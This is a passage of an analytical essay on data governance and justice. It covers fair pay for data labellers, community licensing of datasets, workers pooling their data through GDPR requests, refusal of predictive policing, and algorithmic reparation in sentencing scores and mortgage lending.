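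AymurAI is perhaps the best candidate for a proper study, because courts adopt it at different times. Researchers could compare courts that already use it with courts still waiting, and see whether judges or governments respond differently to reports of abuse. They would learn less by counting deaths. A province with ten feminicides in a typical year could easily have seven one year and thirteen the next by chance, so a policy that saved two lives a year might go unnoticed for a long time.

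There seems to be no good evidence yet that either tool has changed a policy or reduced violence. Feldfeber says of AymurAI that more data will not solve every problem but can lead to better policies. That is plausible, and the lack of evidence does not show that the tools have failed, since governments have not kept the records needed to test them. A complete national register, which the protesters in Buenos Aires demanded in 2015, would make testing them much easier.

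## Who should govern datasets, and how should contributors be paid?

Data Against Feminicide did not settle who should govern its system as it grows or what to pay the people who label its articles. Both questions are harder to settle in the commercial industry for data work, the human labour of collecting, labelling, writing and checking the data behind AI systems. In that industry, the client usually decides what the labels mean, what the work is worth and who owns the result.

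### How companies buy data work

Some technology companies buy data labelling by posting small tasks on online platforms, which treat workers as self-employed and pay them by the task. AFP (2025) reported that Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who lives in Medellín, works for five such platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. Fairwork (2025), a research project in Oxford and Berlin, rated 16 platforms for online work, including several that offer data labelling. It found evidence that most workers earned at least their local minimum wage at only four platforms, and found no evidence that workers could bargain collectively at any of them. Fairwork gives no points without evidence, so some of the other twelve may pay better than their ratings suggest. The Egyptian platform Elharefa rose from 1 point out of 10 to 8 after making 14 changes to its terms of service, but better terms do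 not prove that workers took home more money.

Other technology companies hire outsourcing firms such as Sama and Teleperformance, which employ people directly, often on short contracts. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) worked with the African Content Moderators Union to survey 81 data workers. Most were former content moderators in Kenya, who had removed violent or abusive posts from social media. Of the 56 who disclosed their pay, 47 had earned $500 a month or less, while the average in Kenya was $590. Of the 63 who answered a question about problems at work, 52 said they had feared reprisals for speaking up. The union circulated the questionnaire through its own network, so people with grievances were probably more likely to answer.

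Contracts are less open to that objection. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) helped five moderators in Kenya and Nigeria request their own records from Sama and Teleperformance. They used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European law that can also protect people outside Europe if a company moves their data into or out of Europe. One Teleperformance contract offered 30,000 Kenyan shillings (about $230) a month for a week of 45 to 48 hours, which is less than $1.20 an hour. The contract called the job "Swahili customer representative", and the company had described it orally as translation, but the worker ended up moderating content.

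The same workers have little influence over the datasets they produce. Tighanimine and colleagues cite research showing that outsourcing firms trust quality analysts over moderators, even when the moderators know more about the subject. Sama's confidentiality agreements lasted five years after an employee left and covered almost anything about the company's operations. Someone who knew that a set of labels made no sense in Swahili would therefore have risked a lawsuit by saying so publicly.

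### Tattle's two datasets

Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation that builds tools against online abuse and misinformation, treats people who have faced abuse, or worked closely with its victims, as experts. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) describes eight months of fieldwork there in 2024, including 12 interviews with contributors and staff. Chandhiramowuli also helped Tattle develop its principles on pay and governance, so the study is partly an insider's account.

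One of Tattle's datasets is a lexicon of more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. The entries record details such as how severe a slur is, whether people use it casually and what makes it harmful. In April 2024, eight to ten people from four feminist media organisations met online for an hour each week to add and annotate words in a shared spreadsheet. They pointed out that some sexual slurs against women also demean sex work as an occupation, and suggested adding "profession" to the categories, which already included caste, religion and disability. An annotator on a commercial platform would normally have had to choose from the existing categories.

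MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI, paid for the other dataset. It wanted 2,000 Hindi prompts to test how safely language models respond to two of the 12 hazards in its benchmark, hate and sex-related crimes. Tattle recruited 23 contributors, including social workers, journalists, fact-checkers and psychologists, for six online workshops of 90 minutes each. They discussed reported crimes and stereotypes in small groups. Other contributors or Tattle's staff later turned some of these discussions into prompts, so people who disliked working in shared documents could contribute by talking.

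The contributors also questioned the choice of hazard, arguing that the dataset should cover "sexual violence" instead of "sex-related crimes". Indian law does not generally treat a husband's rape of his adult wife as rape, so a test limited to crimes could miss a model that excused marital rape.

To limit the strain of reading abuse, Tattle opened the documents only during workshops, held at most one workshop a week, and offered counselling. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues studied how Tattle made the datasets but did not test whether the prompts catch more unsafe answers than machine-translated English prompts would.

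### What is fair pay above a living wage?

Campaigners for data workers usually ask for a minimum or living wage, because many earn less. Tattle wanted to pay its contributors as experts but found little guidance on what that meant. It settled on 1,200 rupees an hour (about $13.50), roughly ten times the industry rate in India. Attendance was lower than budgeted, so Tattle shared out the remaining money at 932 rupees per workshop, which raised the rate to about $20 an hour.

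Even so, someone who attended all six workshops would have earned only about $180 for nine hours of work spread over several weeks. A living wage has to support a person who does the job full-time, so Tattle's rate is a poor guide to what Teleperformance should pay a moderator who works 45 hours a week.

Everyone received the same rate, although their circumstances were very different. One contributor, an assistant professor, described the money as "like a gift or a prize" and recognised that others might depend on it. A writer and technology consultant who had worked with Tattle before declined to join because the pay was too low. Tattle could have matched each person's usual fee, but then consultants would have earned more than social workers, whose knowledge the project needed just as much. Paying according to need would have meant asking people about their finances. The flat rate avoids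 both problems, but it makes taking part easiest for people with a secure salary.

For an earlier dataset of about 8,000 tweets, Tattle paid annotators by the task so that they could work at their own pace. For the Hindi prompts, it paid contributors for their time because it wanted open-ended discussion more than a large number of prompts. This suggests that piece rates can be fair for work that divides into similar units, provided the rate allows for units that take longer.

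If all 23 contributors had attended every workshop, their pay would have come to about $4,200, or $2.10 a prompt. At the usual Indian rate, the same hours would have cost about $280. Staff and counselling cost extra. A dataset of a million prompts made this way would cost over $2 million in contributors' pay alone, and Tattle concluded that funders who would pay for a pilot were unlikely to pay for anything much larger. The founder of a data-work company told the researchers that new firms win contracts by quoting very low prices, which drives out firms that pay fairly. A funder could prevent this by requiring every bidder to pay a minimum hourly rate.

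Tattle has also wondered whether to share any future income from the slur list with contributors, as royalties. This would link their pay to the value of the data, but many datasets never earn anything, so contributors would risk going unpaid, which a fee avoids. Tattle would also have to work out who contributed what, which is difficult when several people discussed and edited the same entry.

### Who may license a list of slurs?

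Social media companies have millions of users in India but little in-house knowledge of abuse there, so the slur list would be useful to them. If Tattle gives the list away, companies that neglected these users will benefit from other people's work without paying for it. If Tattle sells it, Tattle becomes harder to tell from an ordinary data vendor. Withholding it would leave people exposed to abuse that the list might have helped detect.

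Most contributors thought Tattle should decide. Many had more urgent concerns, and one journalist asked why anyone was trying to solve online abuse at all. When pressed, contributors generally preferred to let the platforms have the data, even for free. "Not engaging with big tech platforms is not an option," one said, because the companies would never fix the problem on their own. Only one contributor, who had earlier been involved as a researcher, argued for more independence and control over licensing.

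These contributors had a chance to claim more authority and mostly didn't want it, which fits poorly with Monroe-White's definition of emancipatory data science, in which communities make the decisions about their data. Similarly, *Reimagining Data Work* reports that one participant in the feminicide annotation workshops told the organisers she "always had trust in the process".

People can let someone else decide and still govern themselves if they can change their minds. Tattle has not settled whether contributors may withdraw their material or veto a particular use. Withdrawing entries that several people wrote together would be hard, and withdrawing copies that a company had already downloaded would be impossible. It might be more practical to pay a few contributors to review each commercial request before Tattle releases anything. Those who wanted no part in licensing could ignore it,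 and the one who did could make her case to the reviewers.

### Māori speech and the CARE principles

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their members, lands and cultures. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance summarised it in the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. CARE complements the FAIR principles, which are guidelines for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable but do not address who should benefit. Under CARE, each people makes decisions about its data through its own institutions.

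Papa Reo, which builds speech technology for the Māori language, shows how this can work. It is run by Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand. Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2022 that about 2,500 people had recorded 310 hours of speech for Te Hiku in ten days in 2018. Te Hiku had been broadcasting in the language for decades, so speakers had good reason to trust it. Unlike Tattle, it must also answer to an established group of owners.

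Te Hiku considers itself the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. Its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, requires outsiders to ask permission and directs the benefits back to Māori. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues mention it as one of several licences that communities have written to stop others from exploiting their language data.

The CARE principles are not law, and a licence mainly binds people who need Te Hiku's recordings. It does little to stop a company from finding Māori speech elsewhere. When OpenAI released its speech recognition model Whisper in 2022, it listed more than 1,300 hours of training audio labelled as Māori, over four times as much as Te Hiku had collected in its campaign. Te Hiku's staff objected that they did not know where the audio came from or whether anyone had agreed to its use.

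Running a separate system is also expensive, since a community needs its own servers, engineers and legal advice. The New Zealand government has given Papa Reo about NZ$13 million over seven years. Few speakers of small languages can expect similar funding from their governments.

### Uber drivers pool their records

Worker Info Exchange (WIE), a British non-profit organisation, starts with data that a company already holds. Under the GDPR and its British equivalent, drivers have a right to a copy of their records from Uber. One driver's records show what that driver earned but not whether it was typical. Waag's *Worker Info Exchange* describes WIE as a data trust, an organisation that people entrust with their data so that it can act for them. Each driver signs a document allowing WIE to request and receive their records.

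Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, used these records to study 258 British drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. In 2023 Uber introduced "dynamic pricing", under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately. Over the next year, Uber's median share of the fare rose, its share of some fares reached 50%, and most of the drivers earned less per hour. Drivers who join a campaigning organisation may not be typical, and other changes in 2023 could have affected their pay. Still, the app does not show drivers what each passenger paid, so they could not have found this out from it.

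Drivers decide whether to join, and 15 of them attended a session that helped choose what the study would measure. They valued a graph of hourly pay that counted time spent waiting for a job, as a British employment tribunal had said it should. WIE kept the raw files on a laptop that only a senior employee could use, and gave the researchers versions without names. This protected the drivers' privacy but concentrated control over the data. When Stein et al. (2023) asked platform workers to design their own data institutions, privacy, personal choice and usefulness similarly conflicted.

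WIE's approach has the most legal force of the three. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber owed €584,000 for failing to adequately explain its automated dismissal of two drivers, according to WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* (2023). At €4,000 a day, that is 146 days of delay. In 2026 a related Dutch foundation, WIE International, sued Uber over the algorithm that sets pay. Uber has categorically rejected the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm* (2026). The case will test whether data rights can change how a company pays people as well as what it discloses. For now, drivers can obtain a copy of their data, but Uber keeps the original and controls the algorithm.

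This route is slow and requires expert help. Uber typically returned 40 to 45 files per driver, which the researchers had to clean and combine. The African moderators' requests took from November 2024 to March 2025. Teleperformance sent one of them a broken link, and another never received a contract. Tighanimine and colleagues doubt that workers without legal support would have got that far.

### African data ethics and material redress

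*African Data Ethics* (Barrett, Okolo and colleagues, 2025) sets out seven principles based on 47 documents, most of them by African scholars and institutions. One is data self-determination, under which people who supply data should own it and African practitioners should lead projects that use it. The other six cover challenging colonial and domestic power, involving all communities, serving the common good, communal practice, investment in infrastructure, and education. One researcher coded the documents, so the framework is an interpretation of a scholarly debate, not a survey of what Africans want.

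Barrett and colleagues recommend making decisions by consensus, in which people talk until they reach a conclusion that has broad support, serves the common good and is consistent with each party's morals. They want projects to record any dissent. They don't assume that governments represent their citizens, and note that African states have shut down the internet and used Chinese technology for surveillance. A national data agency could prevent foreign control of data without giving any power to the people the data describes.

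Barrett and colleagues go further than the CARE principles or WIE in calling for redress. They draw on African critics of human rights law who argue that "narrative restoration", the recognition of Africans' humanity, must come with "material restoration", meaning tangible action to repair harm. For data, this includes procedures for people harmed by a system to seek restitution, and real consequences for powerful organisations that break their agreements. Contributors should also share in a project's benefits. By this standard, an apology to Kenyan moderators would not be enough without money or treatment for those whose health suffered.

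The framework does not say how to calculate a debt or whom to pay. Suppose a company trained a speech model on recordings of 10,000 people, and only 1,000 of them can be found. It could pay those 1,000, or fund schools that teach the language to everyone's children. The first option compensates individuals and the second benefits the group, and people could reasonably prefer either. (Whether such payments can repair the harm, as supporters of algorithmic reparation hope, is a further question.)

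The framework has no legal force on its own. By 2024, 38 of the African Union's 55 member states had data protection laws, but Barrett and colleagues still see serious gaps in regulation. When the moderators wanted their contracts, they had to rely on European law, which falls short of self-determination.

Local control also requires electricity, internet access, servers and trained staff. Masakhane, a collective that builds language datasets and models for African languages, trains its own contributors to maintain quality and uses existing public datasets to avoid infringing people's privacy. It also bars "parachute research", in which foreign academics collect what they need and leave. BACE, a Ghanaian company, met a narrower need by collecting images of local people's faces so that its identity checks would work better on Black users. Being well represented in the dataset did not give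 local people a say in its use. Barrett and colleagues praise the improvement but ask whether the company checked if local people had concerns about surveillance.

### Does collective control hold back research?

Critics object that asking groups for permission slows research. If a medical study needs the approval of ten communities, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is only 35%. The researchers could go ahead with the communities that agreed, but the results might not apply to the others, who could need treatment most.

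Distrust slows research down too. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood for what they understood to be diabetes research. When they learned that university researchers had also used it to study schizophrenia and migration, the tribe banned the university from its land and sued. It settled in 2010 for $700,000 and the return of the samples. Te Hiku needed only ten days to collect its 310 hours of speech. These cases suggest that collective control can help researchers collect new data faster. Asking permission to use data that researchers already hold does cause delay, but communities could reduce it by agreeing in advance on deadlines and terms for emergencies.

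Collective control could also break data into pieces that nobody can combine. A dataset that people may use only for the benefit of Māori is hard to merge with one that allows any use, and models for small languages often improve when developers pool data from related ones. Barrett and colleagues cite calls for both African ownership and open sharing. Giving different users different terms can partly solve the problem. The Nwulite Obodo licence, for example, gives more generous terms to users in developing countries than to those in rich ones. Communities can also run the same analysis on their own servers and share only the totals, if they can afford the engineers. In WIE's case, collective control created a shared dataset that would not otherwise have existed.

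A more serious weakness of licences is that careful researchers obey them, while less scrupulous companies may take similar material from the internet. A strict licence could therefore put a university at a disadvantage without protecting the community. Solving this would require a law that applied to everyone who trained a model.

The hardest objection to governing data by group is that someone must decide who belongs to the group. WIE International's lawsuit uses a simple rule and covers anyone who has driven at least one Uber trip in any of seven countries since December 2020. Barrett and colleagues define a community as people who share an identity and are emotionally invested in one another. They want to stop companies from calling any convenient collection of people a community, but their definition could exclude a woman who fled her village but still appears in its records. It could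 also help a group's better-placed members take control of who speaks for it, a danger known as elite capture.

One reply is to define membership separately for each dataset, according to whose lives or voices it contains. The same person could then have a say in a Māori speech archive, a drivers' data trust and a hospital database without choosing one identity. Communities can also require each person's consent in addition to the group's, so that people can refuse even if their leaders agree. This does not help someone who wants to share data when the group refuses. With genetic data, both the person and the group have a good case, because DNA reveals something about the person and their relatives.

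## When should a data system be refused, and when can it repair a past wrong?

Some feminist scholars think certain data systems should not exist on any terms, even under a licence or data trust. They practise refusal, a reasoned decision not to collect data, or not to build or use a data system. Others would keep some scoring systems but redesign them to make up for past discrimination, a proposal known as algorithmic reparation.

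### Saying no, with reasons

The best-known statement of refusal, the *Manifest-No*, came out of a workshop that Marika Cifor and Patricia Garcia organised at the University of Michigan in August 2019, according to the university's Institute for Research on Women and Gender (IRWG, *Feminist Data Manifest-No*, 2020). It contains 32 refusals, each paired with a commitment. For example, the group refuses to let data about people be used forever, and commits to laying datasets "to rest" when they no longer serve the people they describe. Manifest-No's *Why Refusal* traces this approach to Indigenous feminist thinkers such as Audra Simpson, for whom rejecting a coloniser's terms also asserts one's own authority.

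One of the group's main reasons is that consent means little when people cannot safely say no, so the group wants "no" to be a real option in every online interaction. The consent principle that Klein and D'Ignazio later proposed uses the same formula from Planned Parenthood and leads to the same conclusion. Mary Louis could have avoided SafeRent's score only by giving up on the apartment, so a clearer consent form would not have made her agreement any freer.

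The group also argues that the same data practice can be harmless to one community and dangerous to another, and that predictive systems push aside the judgement of people who know a community well. These are reasons to refuse particular systems, but few in the group seem to want a world without data. The group commits to entering universities and companies to change them. Refusal can be partial, as when the feminicide activists used software to search the news but refused to use it to decide which deaths to record.

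The *Manifest-No* leaves many practical questions open. It refuses research that "traffics in or profits from pain", yet a register of murdered women is a record of pain, and some families have asked activists to add their relatives to one. The paired commitment to use data for people's "thriving, survivance, and joy" does not clearly settle whether such a register is acceptable.

Refusing also has worse consequences for some people than for others. An engineer who turns down a project can usually find another, but a tenant who turns down a background check may have nowhere to live. *Data Refusal From Below*, by Jonathan Zong and J. Nathan Matias, notes that discussions of refusal often take the standpoint of designers and policymakers, and starts instead from the standpoint of people who refuse.

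### The paradox of exposure

In *Data Feminism*, D'Ignazio and Klein describe a "paradox of exposure", in which the people who would gain the most from being counted also face the most danger from it. Transgender people in the United States face this problem. The federal government's crime survey began asking about gender identity in 2016. Researchers at the Williams Institute used answers from 2017 and 2018 to estimate that trans people suffered about 86 violent crimes per 1,000 people a year, compared with about 22 for everyone else. Police records could not have shown this, because many victims never go to the police and many forces do not record whether a victim is trans.

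In 2022 the office of the Texas attorney general, who opposed medical transition for minors, asked the state's licensing agency about people who had changed the sex on their driving licences. The Washington Post reported that the agency found more than 16,000 changes but would have had to check the records by hand to learn why people had made them, and that it ultimately provided no data. A better database would have left these people more exposed.

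The paradox is easier to manage for statistics than for administrative records, because a survey can discard names after the interviews, whereas a licence has to identify its holder. Even so, a table showing one trans woman in her sixties in a small county would identify her to her neighbours. Statisticians can avoid this by publishing only state totals, but then a local clinic cannot learn how many patients to expect. An agency that has to record a change of sex could delete the old entry after a fixed period, as the *Manifest-No* would suggest.

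People can also protect themselves by lying on a survey. If trans people who have suffered violence are the most reluctant to tell a government interviewer that they are trans, the survey will underestimate how much violence trans people face. Making the question voluntary and credibly promising confidentiality therefore respects consent and improves the data.

Leaving people out of the data can be hostile too. In 2025, under the Trump administration, federal agencies removed questions about gender identity from several surveys. Trans people can choose not to answer such a question, but when a government deletes it, those who wanted to be counted lose that choice and the evidence they might have used against the government.

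### What came after two refusals

In Los Angeles, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition campaigned for years, and eventually succeeded, in getting the police to drop two predictive programmes. PredPol, which D'Ignazio and Klein said should not exist, forecast where crimes would happen. Operation LASER ranked individuals by points. The sociologist Sarah Brayne, who studied the department, found that officers added five points for items such as a violent crime on someone's record or being on parole, and one point for each recent encounter with the police. Someone whom officers had recently stopped ten times could therefore score as high as a parolee with a violent record. A high score also made further stops more likely, and these added more points.

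In March 2019 the department's inspector general reported that officers had chosen people for LASER inconsistently, and that the data could not show whether PredPol reduced crime. The police ended LASER that year and PredPol in April 2020. The chief said they dropped PredPol because the pandemic had strained the budget, so the campaign may not have been the only cause.

The department then introduced "data-informed community-focused policing", which still used crime data to decide where to concentrate officers. In its 2021 report *Automating Banishment*, the coalition argued that this continued the old approach under a new name. The campaign had removed two products, including LASER, whose points system punished people for being stopped, but the police still decided which neighbourhoods to watch. Nobody seems to have established whether residents were safer or less harassed afterwards, which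 would be the best test of the refusal.

Facial recognition followed a similar course. The Algorithmic Justice League's audits led companies to improve their software, but more accurate software also makes surveillance more effective. So the league and Data for Black Lives, a network of activists and data scientists, joined a campaign to keep the technology out of policing. Several companies and legislatures suspended its use. But a ban is weak if officers can get results from other forces. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that police in San Francisco and Austin, which had banned the technology, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

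### Why Davis, Williams and Yang reject neutral fairness

Refusing a data system leaves the inequality it recorded in place. In *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021), the sociologists Jenny Davis and Apryl Williams and the computer scientist Michael Yang propose using algorithms to reduce that inequality, and abandoning those that cannot. They reject what they call "algorithmic idealism", designing software as if society already rewarded people on merit. They argue that in an unequal society, any system that allocates jobs or loans must preserve inequality, worsen it or reduce it, so none has a neutral effect.

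Davis, Williams and Yang's main example of idealism is a recruitment tool that Amazon began developing in 2014. The developers excluded applicants' sex but trained the software on ten years of records from a mostly male workforce. It learned to mark down degrees from women's colleges and membership of women's organisations. Amazon tried to fix the tool but abandoned it because it kept picking up new signs of gender. Davis, Williams and Yang would have put gender back in, raised the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants, and possibly lowered scores that reflected stereotypes of white masculinity. They say Amazon should not use machine learning to hire if it would not accept these changes.

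They make a similar argument about COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that the software wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The software's maker replied that a high score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true because the two tests of fairness conflict, as they did in the constructed city. Davis, Williams and Yang think neither test measures what matters, because equal error rates would not mean equal harm. Police arrest poor Black men more readily, and a prison term does more damage to families and neighbourhoods that have already lost many people to prison.

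They would set a higher threshold for classing a Black defendant as high-risk, and adjust the score for heavy policing. These changes have different justifications. Suppose a score gives one point per arrest, and a court jails anyone with three or more points before trial. A Black man and a white man have each committed four petty offences, but the police patrol the Black man's street twice as heavily and have arrested him four times and the white man twice. The court jails only the Black man. If each arrest on the heavily patrolled street counted as half a point, both men would have two points. This adjustment makes the score a better measure of what people did, so a supporter of neutral fairness should welcome it.

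Suppose another Black man still has four points after the adjustment. His score is accurate, and he is more likely than most to reoffend, partly because earlier spells in jail made him lose his job. Raising the threshold for Black defendants from three to five would release him. This change would compensate him for disadvantages that the score correctly records, without making the score more accurate, so it needs its own moral argument.

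Anyone making that argument has to account for the people he might harm, who are likely to be his neighbours. A defender could reply that jail also harms his neighbours, by taking away a father or a wage, and may make him more likely to offend later. Whether jail prevents more harm than it causes is an empirical question. But if jailing people with four points does more harm than good, the court could raise the threshold for everyone, and nobody would need to defend a rule based on race. Black defendants would benefit most, because the court jails them most often.

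Davis and Williams (2026) extend the argument to book length in *The Injustice of Fairness* and describe fairness efforts so far as unsuccessful. This is too sweeping, because *Gender Shades* and Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the health algorithm both found faults that companies could correct. Fairness research works reasonably well when a system measures the wrong thing, but it has less to offer when the system correctly measures the result of an injustice.

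### Putting a price on repair

Mortgages are a clear example of this second problem. Lenders look closely at the size of the loan relative to the home's value, and at the share of the borrower's income that goes to debt. Families with little wealth do badly on both. In 2019, median family wealth in the United States was $184,000 for white families and $23,000 for Black families. *Beyond Fairness* (So, Lohia, D'Ignazio and colleagues, 2022) tries to trace part of this gap to housing policy, then estimates what it would cost to get rejected Black applicants a good loan.

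For the history, So and colleagues used maps that a federal agency drew in the late 1930s to grade neighbourhoods by lending risk. The lowest grade, D, went largely to neighbourhoods where Black people and immigrants lived. They compared each D-graded neighbourhood with similar ones within 15 kilometres that had better grades, and followed home values from 1940 to 2016. Homes in the D-graded areas were worth less throughout. The gap in the return on buying a home closed after the Fair Housing Act of 1968, but by 2016, after the foreclosure crisis, it was about as wide as before the Act.

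The comparison cannot prove that the grades caused this. Historians disagree about how much lenders used these particular maps, and the neighbourhoods may have differed in ways the census did not record. More cautiously, So and colleagues treat a D grade as a sign of how officials and estate agents saw a place.

To estimate the costs, they trained a simple statistical model on American mortgage decisions from 2020 to predict who would get a prime loan, meaning one without a high-risk interest rate. They left race out of the model, as lenders must. For each Black applicant the model turned down, they calculated the smallest change that would reverse the decision. For example, someone who wanted to borrow $85,000 for a $100,000 home would need a $5,000 grant if the model would accept a loan of 80% of the home's value.

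| | Conventional loans | Government-insured (FHA) loans |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants the model turned down | 41,830 | 52,973 |
| Decisions that money could reverse | 39,028 | 45,055 |
| Total help with down payments | $891 million | none |
| Total help with debts, per month | $3.6 million | $26 million |
| Average down payment help | $41,256 | none |
| Average help with debts, per month | $205 | $578 |

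Dividing the totals by the averages suggests that about 21,600 of the conventional applicants needed a grant and about 17,600 needed help with debts. A programme for everyone in the table whom money could help would cost roughly $1.25 billion in its first year. That is a small sum for the federal government, but it covers only people who applied in 2020. Many others probably never applied because they expected rejection.

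So and colleagues used the model to assess a programme in Evanston, near Chicago. The city offers $25,000 for housing to Black residents who lived there during the decades of legal housing discrimination, or whose ancestors did. In the surrounding county, $25,000 would have reversed the decision for only 500 of 1,843 applicants for conventional loans. If spread over two years of debt payments, the money would have reversed it for 1,513 of 2,266 applicants for FHA loans, about two-thirds. But the help would stop after two years, and a mortgage often lasts 30.

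The model's biggest omission is credit scores, which are missing from the public data. Some applicants who appear to need only a larger down payment might still fail a real lender's credit check. The study by So and colleagues also does not estimate how far the loans would narrow the wealth gap. A $41,256 grant is about a quarter of the difference between median white and Black family wealth, but very few of the country's Black families would receive one. The study cites research by Derenoncourt and others suggesting that even large one-off payments might not close the gap for good, because white families' wealth also grows faster.

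Still, their approach has an important advantage over changing a threshold. If a lender accepts riskier applicants, some of them will lose their homes, as many Black borrowers did after 2008. A grant reduces the risk because the family owes less. It also leaves the lender's formula unchanged and moves the cost from the lender to the public, which allowed or carried out much of the original discrimination.

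### The legal obstacle

American law restricts both approaches. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, but allows "special purpose credit programs" for disadvantaged groups (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under the Act, barred for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programmes. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it had received were opposed (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). In August seven federal agencies withdrew earlier guidance that had encouraged the programmes (Volkova, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*, 2026). Some banks had already ended theirs (Place, *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban*,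 2026).

The bureau also declared that the Act does not cover "disparate impact", harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral. But experts agree that hiding race from a model does not stop it from having discriminatory effects, according to the law article *Race-Aware Algorithms*. A lender now has less reason to fear a lawsuit under this Act over a race-blind formula that rejects Black applicants unusually often, and more reason to fear one over a programme designed to help them. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group sued over the changes on 29 October, according to a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

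Governments face a constitutional test instead. Since a 1989 case about building contracts in Richmond, Virginia, the Supreme Court has required cities and states that favour a racial group to show strong evidence of specific discrimination. Its 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions made such programmes even riskier. Washington State therefore had good reason to begin with research. It studied the harm done by racial covenants, clauses that stopped owners from selling homes to people of certain races, and used the findings to set up a down payment assistance programme. In an interview with Bryan in *Access to Housing and Technology that Repairs*, So gives the programme as an example of reparative technology.

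A government can also change rules for everyone. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) suggests letting struggling homeowners postpone mortgage payments, reducing the effect of one late payment on a credit score, and building more affordable housing. These policies are much easier to defend in court than a reparations programme. They would also avoid a version of the paradox of exposure, because they don't need a list of people by race or ancestry. A reparations programme does, and a later government could use that list for something else.

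### Is it fair to repair by group?

Critics of group remedies object that they may benefit and burden the wrong people. A wealthy Black lawyer could receive a higher hiring score than a poor white man who had done nothing wrong. Courts usually award reparations only when a known wrongdoer has harmed a known victim. Davis, Williams and Yang reply that structural discrimination rarely fits this pattern, because its harm comes from thousands of decisions by officials, banks and neighbours, many of them now dead. Requiring a single culprit would leave most of that harm without a remedy.

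This reply explains why somebody should pay, but not why the rejected job applicant should. Public grants are less open to the objection because they spread the cost across all taxpayers. A city's obligations outlast its residents, so taxpayers can owe a share even if they never discriminated against anyone, just as they pay interest on debts that the city took on before they were born.

Who should receive reparations depends on what they are for, and philosophers disagree about that, as Zhang (2023) points out in *Redress and worldmaking*. If the aim is to redress a past wrong, Evanston is right to ask where applicants' families lived, and a recent immigrant from Nigeria has no claim. If the aim is to build a fairer world, the immigrant's present disadvantages matter more than her ancestry. Helping everyone with little wealth would serve the second aim and avoid racial categories, but each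 person would receive less, and the discrimination might never be acknowledged.

Some would consider that omission serious. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Margaret Walker, who holds that those responsible for a wrong must acknowledge it and accept that the victims deserve repair. A secret bonus in a hiring formula fails this test even if it gets more women hired, because the women never learn that anyone owed them anything. Evanston's programme comes closer, since the city openly says what the money is for.

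### Can AI serve people who want to abolish prisons?

People who refuse one institution's use of AI may still want it for their own work. In *AI for Abolition?*, Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025) asked practitioners of restorative and transformative justice about this. These practitioners bring together people who caused harm and people who suffered it, to repair the harm without police or prison. The researchers interviewed nine practitioners with nearly 100 years of combined experience, then invited six to a "dreaming session" where small groups imagined technology that could help them settle a conflict.

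The practitioners mostly wanted help with paperwork, such as agendas, emails and background research. They also wanted statistics, because funders would ask how many people they had helped. Other ideas included software to record sessions, analyse their tone and help practitioners talk through a difficult day, but the practitioners did not ask for a machine to run the sessions.

Recording sessions raises the paradox of exposure again. A transcript could help a practitioner notice that someone had gone quiet, but it could also contain a confession. Depending on local law, a prosecutor might be able to obtain the transcript and use it to imprison someone the process was meant to keep out of prison. A few handwritten notes, or none, may therefore be better than an accurate record.

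The team drew six principles from the interviews, beginning with "violence creates more violence", and turned them into 12 questions for judging a language model's answers. These include whether the model avoids words such as "punishment" and whether it recognises when the police or a university office would make things worse. The team planned to give several models the same prompts ten times each and have people with relevant knowledge compare the answers. They had not yet run the tests when they published, so the question in their title remains unanswered.

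The 12 questions check whether a model's answers reflect the practitioners' values, but none directly tests whether its advice would keep the injured person safe. A model could score well by using the right vocabulary while missing signs that a violent partner was about to attack again. Adding a few cases in which experienced practitioners would themselves call for outside help would make the test harder to pass by telling practitioners what they want to hear.

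### Choosing between them

A useful first question is what a system would do if it worked perfectly. A perfect LASER would still have directed police attention at people for things they had not yet done, so residents who objected to that had no reason to wait for a more accurate version. A perfect version of the health algorithm would have sent nurses to the sickest patients, which almost everyone wanted, so correcting the algorithm made sense.

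A data system can serve a good purpose and still create records that endanger the people in them. Whether to refuse it then depends on who holds the records now and who could get them in ten years. Anonymous surveys and early deletion can make a count of trans people safe enough to be worth having. If a list must include names and a hostile official could demand it, the people on it have a strong case for refusing, even if they trust the agency that keeps it.

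Repair is most justified when a score accurately reflects the effects of an earlier injustice, as with mortgage applicants whose families could not build up wealth. Giving those applicants money is usually better than changing their scores, for the reasons So's model suggests. Changing scores makes more sense when people lack something money cannot provide, such as a fair chance at a job, although the harm to rejected applicants is then harder to justify.

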